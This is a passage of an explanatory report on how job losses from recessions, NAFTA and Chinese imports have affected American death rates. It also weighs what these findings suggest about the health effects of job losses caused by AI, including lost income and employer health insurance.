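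Vellore Arthi, Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon raised this concern about migration in *Estimating the Recession-Mortality Relationship when Migration Matters*. To address it, Finkelstein and colleagues followed 6.6 million older Americans enrolled in Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, and used where each person lived in 2003 to allow for later moves. This reduced the estimated fall in mortality for 2007 to 2009 from 0.51 to 0.37 per cent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. The smaller effect is still statistically significant, but the average for the whole period to 2016 (0.34 per cent) isn't. Migration may therefore account for part of the initial fall, but not all of it.

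### How deaths can fall while job losers die sooner

Death rates fell by similar percentages at all adult ages. Because old people die at much higher rates, about three quarters of the deaths avoided were among people over 65, few of whom had jobs.

This helps reconcile the two findings. Suppose a tenth of working-age adults lost their jobs and their death rate rose by 15 per cent. People under 65 account for only about a quarter of American deaths, so total deaths would rise by roughly 0.4 per cent (0.25 × 0.1 × 0.15). If the same recession lowered everyone's risk of death by 2.7 per cent for other reasons, total deaths would still fall by 2.3 per cent, and the harm to people who lost their jobs would not be visible in national death rates.

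Cleaner air is the best-supported of these other reasons. Pollution fell more where the recession was worse, and it stayed lower. Finkelstein and colleagues calculate that this could explain anything from a fifth of the fall in deaths to all of it. They found little evidence for earlier researchers' suggestions that people with more free time look after themselves better, that infections spread less when fewer people go to work, or that nursing homes provide better care during recessions. Fewer road deaths accounted for about 7 per cent of the total fall.

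The range for air pollution is very wide, and lower pollution does not easily explain why the death rate did not fall among people with more than a high school education, who breathed much of the same air. Perhaps people with less education lived closer to busy roads and factories, or were already in poorer health and so had more to gain.

Between 2010 and 2016, suicides also fell in the harder-hit places, by 1.7 per cent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. This is surprising because earlier studies had linked rising unemployment to more suicides. Deaths of despair as a whole fell by 1.4 per cent per point, whereas competition from China had raised them. So large job losses in the United States don't always lead to more of these deaths.

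Ten years may be too short to see all of the harm. Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter (2020) found that Americans who entered the labour market during a recession, at ages 16 to 22, had higher death rates in the long run. Very few people die in their twenties, so harm to this group would barely affect the totals for 2007 to 2016.

### How exposed each place was to NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect on 1 January 1994 and gradually removed tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. American trade with Canada was already mostly free of tariffs, so the main change for the United States was lower tariffs on Mexican goods. Economists expected a small effect because trade with Mexico was worth about 1.4 per cent of American national income and the average tariff on Mexican goods was only about 2 per cent. But some industries had much more protection,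 and their factories were concentrated in particular places.

Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi adopted a measure of each commuting zone's exposure that other economists had devised:

exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local workers × Mexico's strength in that industry × the American tariff on it).

The shares of workers date from 1980 and the tariffs from 1990, so NAFTA can't have affected either. Mexico's strength in an industry is roughly its share of world exports in that industry divided by its share of all world exports, leaving out sales to the United States. A country with 1.5 per cent of all exports but 3 per cent of clothing exports would score 2 for clothing. The researchers divided each score by the average across industries.

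In an invented example, a tenth of the workers in one zone make clothes. Mexico's score for clothing is twice the average and the tariff is 10 per cent, so the zone's exposure is 0.1 × 2 × 10 = 2. In another zone, a tenth of the workers make aircraft parts, for which Mexico's score is a quarter of the average and the tariff is 2 per cent, so its exposure is 0.1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.05. Both zones have the same proportion of factory workers, but the first is 40 times as exposed.

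Differences like this matter because American manufacturing was already in decline. In a simple comparison of industrial and non-industrial places, deaths with other causes would have looked like effects of NAFTA. The researchers instead compared changes in 722 zones from 1986 to 2008, allowing for separate yearly changes in each of four broad regions and in each of three groups of zones with similar levels of manufacturing and similar populations. The estimates therefore depend largely on what a zone's factories made.

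### Higher mortality for fifteen years

Before 1994, death rates in zones more and less exposed to NAFTA followed the same trend. They slowly diverged afterwards, as tariffs fell and factory jobs disappeared. From 1994 to 2008, mortality in the most exposed quarter of zones rose by an average of 1.9 per cent relative to the least exposed quarter. This relative increase averaged 1.0 per cent up to 2000 and 2.7 per cent after that.

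If the gap in exposure between those two quarters is set to 1, the average American lived in a zone with an exposure of 0.35. NAFTA therefore raised mortality by about 0.68 per cent on average (1.93 × 0.35). The United States had around 2.4 million deaths a year in this period, so this would mean about 16,000 extra deaths a year, if the local effects can be added up.

The result held when the researchers accounted for Chinese imports and for where Purdue had marketed OxyContin most heavily. It also held within the South, the most exposed region. The effect was smaller, but still statistically significant, when the researchers used counties instead of commuting zones.

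The next table shows how much mortality rose in the most exposed quarter relative to the least exposed, by people's age when NAFTA began.

| Age in 1994 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| 25–44 | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| 45–64 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Men aged 25 to 44 had both the largest percentage rise in mortality and the largest fall in employment. But men aged 25 to 64 accounted for only about a third of the additional deaths, while people over 65 accounted for about half. Three quarters of the additional deaths in that older group were among women, most of them widows. So job loss must have harmed many people besides the workers who lost their jobs, unless NAFTA affected exposed places in some other way.

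Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that older women lost financial help from their families. In survey data, widows over 65 received twice as much money from their children and grandchildren as married women of the same age. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers have no direct evidence that these payments fell. Most older Americans also had Social Security pensions that did not depend on local factory jobs, so losing family money could explain the deaths only if it had a large effect. Health surveys do not clearly show that people in exposed places went to the doctor less.

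Deaths from nearly every major cause increased. Smoking also increased, particularly among men aged 45 to 64, and more people described their health as fair or poor.

Deaths from infectious disease had one of the larger increases, which suggests that AIDS treatment may have distorted the results. In 1994 AIDS was the leading cause of death among American men aged 25 to 44, and new drugs sharply reduced these deaths from 1996. If AIDS deaths fell most in large cities that NAFTA hardly affected, young men elsewhere would seem to be doing worse even if NAFTA had not harmed them. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the gap in infectious deaths among these men was widest after 2000, and their deaths from other causes, including digestive and metabolic diseases, also rose.

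In *The Silk Road of Ashes*, Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026) studied NAFTA independently with a similar method and found that mortality among people aged 25 to 55 rose by 2.1 per cent in highly exposed areas compared with less exposed ones. They roughly estimate that people who lost their jobs because of NAFTA had 7.3 per cent higher mortality, near the bottom of the range for the Pennsylvania men. Possible reasons they give are lower incomes, lost wealth, disability and poorer health insurance, but Finkelstein and colleagues found no change in the share of people with insurance.

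Finkelstein and colleagues also converted their results into an effect per lost job. Most displaced workers soon find other work, and von Wachter has estimated that for every ten people displaced, employment falls by about one. A one-percentage-point fall in employment caused by NAFTA raised mortality by about 1.5 per cent. If ten people in every hundred were displaced to produce that fall, each lost job raised the worker's mortality by 15 per cent, which is within the Pennsylvania range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation assigns all the extra deaths to people who lost jobs, although half of those who died were over 65.

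### Do the deaths outweigh the gains from trade?

The rise in deaths was small in percentage terms, but so were NAFTA's economic benefits. Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro had earlier estimated that the agreement raised American real wages by 0.11 per cent. Finkelstein and colleagues compared this gain with the fall in remaining life expectancy for a 45-year-old man. That fall was about 0.093 per cent, equivalent to about 3 in every 100 such men losing a year of life.

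To get the cost as a share of yearly spending, the model multiplies the percentage of life lost by one plus the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. If a year of life is worth twice what a person spends in a year, the cost is 0.093 × 3, or 0.28 per cent, and the man is worse off by 0.17 per cent overall. If it is worth five times as much, he is worse off by 0.45 per cent. The model is very simple and leaves out some benefits of trade, such as new technology, but it shows that a small rise in mortality, which estimates of the gains from trade usually ignore, can outweigh a small rise in income.

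### Factory jobs and other jobs

NAFTA and the Great Recession destroyed different kinds of jobs. Chicago Booth's *Free Trade May Have Cost American Lives as Well as Jobs* reports that manufacturing accounted for only 19 per cent of American jobs in 1993 but about 80 per cent of those lost to NAFTA. Most of the jobs lost in the Great Recession were in other industries.

*Trading Goods for Lives* compares four kinds of job loss on the same scale. The table shows the change in mortality for each one-point fall in the employment-to-population ratio.

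| Source of the job losses | Share in manufacturing | Change in mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |
| Ordinary yearly changes, 1986–2008 | 33% | −0.35% |
| NAFTA | 82% | +1.44% |
| Chinese imports | 91% | +1.54% |

The four cases fit a clear pattern, but they could still differ for other reasons. For instance, trade shocks develop slowly, while recessions arrive suddenly. To test whether the type of job mattered when the timing was the same, Finkelstein and colleagues returned to the Great Recession, in which some zones mainly lost factory jobs and others mainly lost jobs in shops, offices or construction.

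They found that a fall in manufacturing employment equal to one per cent of the adult population raised mortality by an average of 1.4 per cent between 2007 and 2016. A fall of the same size in other employment lowered it by 1.1 per cent. Both effects grew over time, but the rise in mortality from lost manufacturing jobs grew more, from 0.4 per cent in the first three years to 1.8 per cent later.

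With these two numbers, one can estimate what any mixture of job losses would do:

change in mortality = 1.4 × the manufacturing share − 1.1 × the share in other industries.

If 80 per cent of the jobs lost are in manufacturing, each point of lost employment raises mortality by 0.9 per cent (1.12 − 0.22). If 15 per cent are in manufacturing, it lowers mortality by about 0.7 per cent (0.21 − 0.94). The effects cancel out when manufacturing accounts for 44 per cent of the losses (1.1 ÷ 2.5).

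This illustration differs slightly from the paper's own predictions, which use a related statistical method and the exact share for each shock. Those predictions are a 1.1 per cent rise for NAFTA and a 1.4 per cent rise for Chinese imports. Working backwards from them gives a break-even share of about 43 per cent, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

Uncertainty in the estimates matters much more. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of factory losses runs from about 0.6 to 2.2 per cent, which alone would put the break-even share anywhere between a third and nearly two thirds.

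Estimates from a recession predict the effects of trade agreements well, which is encouraging because the recession data contain no information about NAFTA. However, the prediction for NAFTA has a wide interval, from a fall of 0.2 per cent to a rise of 2.5 per cent, so many quite different results would also have agreed with it.

The split also doesn't hold everywhere, since East Germany lost most of its factory jobs without a lasting rise in overall deaths. The American estimates show an association between types of job and deaths in one country over about thirty years, under its social insurance system and with the drugs sold there.

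### Why factory jobs might be different

In the Great Recession, losses of factory jobs were associated with higher mortality and losses of other jobs with lower mortality, whether or not the workers were men aged 25 to 44. The researchers looked at these men separately because they hold a large share of factory jobs and may react worse than other people to losing work, which could have explained the difference between industries. The test divided lost jobs into four groups, by whether they were factory jobs and whether men of this age had held them.

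That is fairly good evidence against an explanation based only on sex and age. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers had to use a household survey to estimate the number of jobs by age and sex for each industry in each place. Errors in those estimates could obscure real differences between the groups.

Factory jobs may also have been unusually good. They paid better than the alternatives, more of them were unionised, and workers stayed in them longer. A machinist who has to take a warehouse job may permanently lose a third of his pay, while a shop assistant can often find work in another shop. Finkelstein and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation and have not tested it. A good test would be whether losing well-paid jobs outside manufacturing also raises mortality. The answer matters for AI because many office jobs pay a similar premium.

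The premium may explain why losing factory work is harmful, but it can't explain why mortality falls when other jobs disappear. For mortality to fall, a recession must somehow benefit people who keep their jobs or don't work at all. Cleaner air is the obvious candidate, but factories pollute more than shops or offices, so closing them should clean the air more and save more lives.

Finkelstein and colleagues found no effect of NAFTA on pollution, but their data covered only 234 counties, with 40 per cent of the population, so they could easily have missed an effect. Perhaps the cleaner air of the Great Recession came mainly from less driving, construction and electricity use, which need not fall much when a textile mill closes. Or the harm from lost factory jobs may be large enough to outweigh any benefit from cleaner air. It is hard to choose between these explanations without better pollution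 data.

It might also matter whether jobs come back. Case and Deaton think deaths of despair result from long decline, not a temporary fall in income, and the growing harm from lost factory jobs fits that view. But *Lives versus Livelihoods* found that a worse initial shock in the Great Recession went with lower mortality in 2010–16 both where employment recovered slowly and where it recovered quickly. The estimates aren't precise enough to rule out a modest difference between the two groups of areas.

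### From local areas to the whole country

Like the comparisons of Russian regions, these estimates leave out any effect that was the same everywhere, a problem economists call the missing intercept. In the Great Recession, such effects could include those of the stock market's fall or a nationwide fear of unemployment. American mortality fell more slowly after the recession than before it, in both lightly and badly hit places. Slower medical progress or the recession itself might be responsible.

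The NAFTA estimate mainly omits benefits that reached the whole country, such as cheaper goods. To estimate how many lives these could have saved, Finkelstein and colleagues assumed that extra income lengthens life as much as the gap between rich and poor Americans suggests. This is generous, because studies of people who receive extra money usually find little or no effect on mortality. Even so, including the benefits reduced the estimated loss of life expectancy for a 45-year-old man only from 0.093 to 0.090 per cent. The omitted benefits are therefore unlikely to change the NAFTA result much.

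The answer is less clear for recessions. In *The Impact of the Great Recession on Mortality*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Profili (2026) tried to estimate the national effect directly with a dynamic factor model, which explains the movements of many statistics by a few common forces, such as the state of the whole economy. They found that the recession lowered mortality by about 2 per cent for at least ten years, according to EconoTimes' *NBER Paper Estimates Great Recession Cut U.S. Average Annual Age-Adjusted Mortality* (2026). This is close to the 2.3 per cent from the local comparison, which suggests that the national effects the local comparison leaves out were small.

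That is the best available evidence on the national question, but much depends on how a model estimates what would have happened without the recession. Bianchi, Bianchi and Song, in *The Long-Term Impact of the COVID-19 Unemployment Shock on Life Expectancy*, also used national statistics over time but reached the opposite conclusion, estimating that mortality rises after a sudden increase in unemployment. They calculated that the unemployment shock of 2020 was two to five times the usual size and would cause a significant number of deaths. With so few national recessions to study, it isn't surprising that reasonable methods disagree.

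Very large shocks may also affect deaths differently. David Cutler, Wei Huang and Adriana Lleras-Muney (2016) studied almost three dozen countries over 200 years and found that small recessions went with lower mortality and large ones with higher mortality. Ruhm (2015), in *Health Effects of Economic Crises*, tentatively concluded from American data for 1976 to 2013 that crises affect mortality much as milder downturns do. The zones hit worst by the Great Recession also fit the same pattern as the others. But even in the worst-hit zone, the unemployment rate rose by less than 12 percentage points, and the federal government kept paying pensions and benefits, so the American results can't show whether deaths would still fall in a much deeper slump.

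## How AI job losses compare with the earlier shocks

By late 2026 the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than past growth would have predicted. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that counted about 31.9 million of these jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, rather than to large numbers of dismissals.

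Like a count of excess deaths, this shortfall depends on the baseline. The actual number of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or 2 per cent, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. By comparison, Hungary lost 41 per cent of its manufacturing jobs in eight years. The researchers also warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level job advertisements in the year to June 2026 were 3 to 8 per cent below their average since 2021, while across the broader economy they hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing entry-level hiring, but the same industries may instead have hired too many people in 2021 and 2022.

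### Young workers, pay and call centres

The best evidence that AI is involved concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent in relative terms, after adjustment for firm-wide changes, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was mainly in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping a person do it.

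According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the fall in employment when they left out jobs that people can do from home, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it.

Two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree about AI's effect on new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them took work in lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment in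 June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result.

Both could be right, because a graduate who trained as an analyst and works in a café isn't counted as unemployed, and an average for all graduates can hide worse outcomes in a few subjects. Fairlie and Wu also checked whether unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, but the only link they report is with occupations that people can do remotely.

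Pay may also fall where the number of jobs doesn't. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. It reports a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 where people used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimates the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, so the 6.7 per cent is presumably how far pay fell below what it would otherwise have been. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lost more (10.7 per cent), and top earners had no significant loss.

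Brynjolfsson and colleagues found roughly the opposite, that employers cut jobs and left pay unchanged. But a study of whole occupations could easily miss a fall in employment among beginners. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 per cent of the jobs in an occupation, a loss of 16 per cent of those jobs reduces its total employment by only 1.3 per cent.

Call centres were among the first workplaces where many people expected AI to replace staff. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not done so in any quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of call-centre workers who change jobs move into better-paid technical work. Half move to other customer service, sales or office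 jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines is an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, says AI is helping the industry expand, as Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Companies may be moving the work to cheaper countries while the total amount of it shrinks worldwide.

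Employers rarely cite AI as the reason for layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas linked about 55,000 American layoffs to AI in 2025 (Angelo 2026, *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*). Layoffs and closures of all kinds end about 30 million American jobs in an ordinary year.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of job losses are much higher than these figures. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has given a timeline of a year and a half. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says AI has so far displaced fewer workers than he thought it would.

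Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Their range is 6 to 16 million, depending partly on how fast employers adopt automation. They think that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one in seven of the 11 million could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

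Full automation would leave human work with no economic value. David Autor, the MIT economist who led much of the research on Chinese imports, considers it unlikely and in any case a long way off. In Mounk's interview, *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, Autor expects hands-on work to need people for decades, even with great progress in robotics. The forecasts therefore range from eighteen months for half of entry-level office jobs to many decades, or never, for all human work. The company leaders know the technology well, but they have a financial interest in selling it.

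### Five features compared

The table compares AI with three of the earlier shocks. The entries for AI describe what had happened by late 2026 or what seems likely.

| | Russia | East Germany | Chinese imports to the US | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Worst damage within three years | Employment down 35% in three years | About 15 years, fastest after 2001 | Slow so far |
| Number of people | Most employees owed back wages by 1998 | About a third of all jobs | 1 to 2 million jobs | 1.5 million missing US office jobs, not all due to AI |
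| Who they are | Working-age men with little schooling died most | Almost every kind of worker | Factory workers, mostly without degrees | Mainly young office workers |
| Where they live | Whole country, worst in industrial cities | Whole region | Factory towns | Whole country, perhaps worst in big cities |
| Output and public revenue | Both collapsed | Output fell, and the West paid | National output grew, but factory towns suffered | Output likely to rise, revenue uncertain |

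Autor thinks the speed of a shock matters a great deal. In his view, American factories would have lost most of their labour-intensive work anyway over a couple of decades, and workers could have adjusted at that pace. In 2025 he advised against comparing AI with Chinese imports because he expected AI to take effect more slowly. London disagrees, arguing that recent progress suggests a faster change. The Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager also thinks AI is arriving as quickly as NAFTA did, whereas machines entered factories gradually.

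Employment figures support Autor so far. But firms often stop hiring before they lay people off, so job losses could still speed up after a slow start.

The number of people at risk is just as uncertain. *AI versus the China Shock*, by the American think tank the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), is the most detailed comparison of AI with Chinese imports. It identifies about 6 million workers, 5 per cent of the workforce, in the industries where those imports grew most, and estimates job losses at 1 to 2 million. Some articles give about 4 million, but that appears to be the total fall in factory employment, and Autor says China caused only part of it.

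EIG counted a task as exposed to AI if AI could at least halve the time it takes. Less than 1 per cent of American workers are in occupations where 90 per cent of tasks are exposed, but 27 per cent are in occupations where at least half are. The ratings come from human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4, so they may understate what current systems can do. Exposure doesn't always lead to job losses. Slok points out that the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in a decade, although AI can now do parts of their work.

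### Who would lose work, and where

EIG's main argument is that AI threatens the kinds of people who coped well with Chinese imports. Most of the workers hit hardest by imports had no education beyond high school. Among factory workers in industries exposed to imports, the worst-paid third lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost no income. In EIG's broadest group of workers exposed to AI, most have a bachelor's degree and 43 per cent are among the best-paid third of all earners.

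The evidence on imports is sound, but it may not apply to AI. Well-paid factory employees left early for other firms and industries, most of which Chinese imports had not harmed. An accountant replaced by AI may find that employers in every industry need fewer accountants. EIG's view that the victims will be well paid is also disputed. Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70 per cent of declining employment to be in the lowest-paid two fifths of the workforce, mainly in office support, sales and transport.

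The age pattern also differs. London cites research by Autor and others showing that job growth outside manufacturing offset about 60 per cent of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010, but that almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Older workers bore the loss then, whereas with AI they have mostly kept their jobs so far and beginners have been shut out. A new graduate has more education than a laid-off machinist but probably less experience and fewer savings.

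Many of the other people at risk are women, who hold most office support jobs in the United States. In poorer countries, according to research by the UN's International Labour Organization cited by Revelio Labs, the jobs most exposed to automation are often the entry-level office jobs that gave women and young people a route into steady work.

EIG expects AI's effects to be spread far more evenly across the country than those of Chinese imports. The ten local labour markets most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have 1.2 times the average. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, instead predicts that the damage will be concentrated in a "wired belt" of cities, much as factory closures were in the rust belt. Using his index, he estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are at risk. He expects 14 knowledge centres, including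 San Jose, Boston and Raleigh-Durham, to face 3.6 times the job losses and over five times the lost income of traditional manufacturing areas.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because EIG compares each area with the national average, while Chakravorti compares the knowledge centres with manufacturing areas, where AI threatens relatively few jobs. He also predicts job losses, whereas EIG measures only exposure. High salaries in the knowledge centres would make the lost income even larger.

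If AI job losses are spread evenly across the country, most towns should avoid the fate of a place that loses its only large employer, but people who lose their jobs will have fewer places to move to for work. London notes that few Americans left areas exposed to Chinese imports, partly because the places they might have moved to were losing jobs too. EIG argues that a central bank can fight a national slump by lowering interest rates, which could do little for a few badly hit towns. Lower rates would help workers if employers met the extra demand by hiring people, but employers might meet some of it with more AI.

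### A larger economy and a poorer treasury

Output shrank in Russia, but AI would probably raise it, since employers adopt AI to produce more at lower cost. Autor, quoted in Rogelberg (2026), *'The gains will be substantial'*, says American firms faced Chinese competitors that charged much less, whereas many firms will find that AI makes them more productive, even while they displace workers. He expects no repeat of the China shock, both for that reason and because AI affects particular job functions in every industry.

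Slok thinks AI is following "the same playbook" as Chinese imports, and he expects it to create more jobs than it destroys. American unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Cheaper parts helped manufacturers, whose real value added grew by 50 per cent between 2001 and 2024.

He may be right about the totals, but death rates rose in the places most exposed to imports while the national economy was growing. His own study with Edlich also suggests that AI is already lowering pay at the bottom but not at the top.

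Schrager sees the deaths that followed the trade agreement as a warning about AI, though she remains optimistic about its overall benefits. She suggests that new technology may damage public finances less than trade does, because an automated factory stays open and may become more profitable. Whether that protects government revenue depends on what is taxed. Many states raise much more from wages than from profits, partly because they charge social insurance contributions only on pay.

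Suppose wages are 55 per cent of a national income of 100, and the government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of profits. It collects 16.5 from wages and 6.75 from profits, a total of about 23.3. AI then raises national income to 110, but the share paid in wages falls to 35 per cent. The government collects 11.6 from wages and 10.7 from profits, a total of 22.3. Its revenue has fallen by 4 per cent although the economy has grown by 10 per cent. National income would have to grow by about 15 per cent to keep revenue level, and by then more people would probably need benefits.

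According to Autor, the American wage share has dropped by about eight percentage points over a couple of decades, from above 60 per cent, and a further fall of 20 points, as in this example, would be "pretty seismic". He worries about the politics as much as the money. Most people now pay into the state through their work and also draw on it. If their labour lost its value, they would only draw on it, and he doubts that a system of taxing a few rich people to support everyone else would last.

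Countries that use AI but don't own much of it could do worse. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned about $40 billion in 2025. If its foreign customers gave that work to AI systems, most of the profit would presumably go abroad, and the Philippines would lose both output and tax revenue. That would resemble Russia's position more than America's, though on a much smaller scale.

### Comparisons with Germany and Russia

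London uses Chinese imports and East Germany to illustrate two possible futures. In the first, help comes slowly and people suffer mainly from lost pay. In the second, the money arrives but the work doesn't come back. A country transformed by AI would have to raise the money itself, though unlike East Germany it could draw on a growing economy.

Cornia compares the post-Soviet crisis with new technology only as a general warning. Like Russia's shock, an AI shock could reach the whole country at once and barely show in the unemployment rate. The two differ in most other ways, because nothing about AI implies runaway prices, a collapse in output or a breakdown of policing.

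### Two scenarios

In slow attrition, employers hire fewer beginners and don't replace many of the people who leave. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that 6 to 16 million Americans would have to find a different kind of work over ten years. That would be 4 to 10 per cent of the workforce, or at most 1.6 million people a year.

Unemployment might hardly rise, and much of the damage would be hard to see. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims, but graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. Older workers who lost a job for reasons other than AI would also struggle to find a similar one. This scenario fits the evidence up to late 2026 better than mass displacement does.

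In mass displacement, employers replace experienced workers too. If, for example, half of EIG's broadest exposed group lost their jobs within three years and found no others, that would put 13.5 per cent of American workers, or more than 20 million people, out of work. That is about three times the average rise in unemployment in the Great Recession, so the fall in death rates during that recession is a poor guide to what would happen.

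EIG considers such an outcome unlikely, because replacing millions of workers would require huge amounts of computing hardware and data centres take time to build. It adds that if AI did upend the labour market overnight, comparisons with past shocks would be pointless. That claim goes too far, because East Germany lost more than twice as large a share of its jobs in three years, which provides at least one precedent for a loss of work on this scale.

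## Which causes of death could carry over to AI job losses

The earlier shocks harmed people in several ways at once, and AI would repeat only some of those harms. People could easily lose their pay and the standing that goes with a job. AI seems much less likely to make vodka cheap and plentiful or to wreck a country's public services, though neither is impossible.

### Lost income

Some loss of income looks very likely, because pay has already fallen behind in the occupations where people use AI most. The number of deaths this would cause is harder to estimate.

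The comparison of Russian regions and the Hungarian interviews both suggest that poverty alone didn't cause most of the deaths in those countries. The best evidence that poverty does matter comes from the United States, where robots did less harm in states with more generous unemployment insurance, though those states differed in other ways too.

In most studies, extra money does little to lengthen people's lives, and Finkelstein and colleagues cite some in which it may have done harm by paying for drink and drugs. But the effects of losing money may not simply be the reverse of the effects of gaining it. A family that receives a windfall can leave it in the bank, while a family that loses a third of its pay may fall behind on the mortgage or put off seeing a doctor.

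Lost pay would probably cause many deaths only if it outlasted people's savings and benefits. An accountant with a year's salary saved who finds similar work within six months should be all right, but a call-centre worker who has to take a worse-paid job permanently is in more danger.

### Health insurance through an employer

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through their own job or a relative's. KFF, a health research organisation, counts 165.6 million people under 65 with such cover in March 2025 (*What Are the Recent Trends in Employer-Based Health Coverage?*, 2026). Hussein's *Health insurance costs keep climbing for American workers, a new survey finds* (2026) gives almost 157 million, presumably from a different survey.

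Employer health insurance covers 82.5 per cent of people with incomes of at least four times the poverty line, but only 22.5 per cent of those below twice the poverty line. If AI mainly displaces well-paid office workers, as EIG expects, the job losses will affect the people who depend most on this insurance.

Family health insurance through an employer costs an average of $28,303 in 2026, of which the worker pays $7,471, according to KFF's *Private Insurance*. Federal law usually lets people keep this insurance for up to 18 months after a layoff, but they have to pay the whole premium. That is nearly four times what they paid before, while they have no wage.

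The alternatives are getting weaker. In states that never extended Medicaid to most poor adults, 18.1 per cent of adults under 65 had no insurance in 2025, compared with 9.0 per cent in other states, according to CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites an official estimate that recent changes to Medicaid could leave another 10 million people uninsured over a decade. It also reports that about 5 million fewer people were likely to buy subsidised policies in 2026 because some of the subsidies had expired. KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026) found that insurers were adding about four percentage points to premiums because they expected healthier customers to leave.

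Young Americans have some protection because they can stay on a parent's health insurance policy until they turn 26. That covers most of the age group in which AI seems to have reduced hiring so far. But it only helps if the parent has a policy, which usually depends on a job too.

The evidence that losing health insurance caused many of the deaths in earlier shocks is fairly weak. The best evidence that insurance matters is that robots did less harm in US states with broader Medicaid programmes. But job loss also raised mortality among Danish and Dutch men, who kept their health cover, and few of the Hungarian interviewees mentioned losing the factory doctor. Losing insurance would probably make AI job losses more dangerous in the United States, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of death there. It would matter much less in countries where everyone has cover.

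### What happens when people stop working but keep their income

Losing a job usually means losing pay, so it's hard to tell how much harm comes from the loss of status, routine and purpose. Retirement can help separate these losses from the loss of pay, because many people stop working when a pension begins.

Americans can claim a Social Security pension from age 62, and about a third do so immediately. In *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, Fitzpatrick and Moore used exact dates of birth and death to compare death rates just before and just after that age. The male death rate rose by about 2 per cent at 62, when nothing else that affects men's health should change suddenly. The change among women was smaller and could have been due to chance.

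NBER's summary of the research, *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018), puts the total at 11,000 additional deaths between 1979 and 2012, or a little over 300 a year. Incomes and insurance coverage did not change noticeably at 62, which suggests that leaving work was responsible. The rise was larger among unmarried men and men who hadn't finished high school, who were also more likely to stop work at that age. There was no similar jump at other ages, or at 62 before pensions became available at that age.

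If the whole increase fell on the third of men who claimed immediately, their death rate rose by about 6 per cent. That is close to the lowest estimates for men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. But traffic accidents, chronic lung disease and lung cancer accounted for nearly half of the extra deaths. Retirement can't have caused the lung cancers, which take many years to develop, although heavier smoking might have hastened the deaths of men who were already ill. The study also can't show whether the higher death rate lasted.

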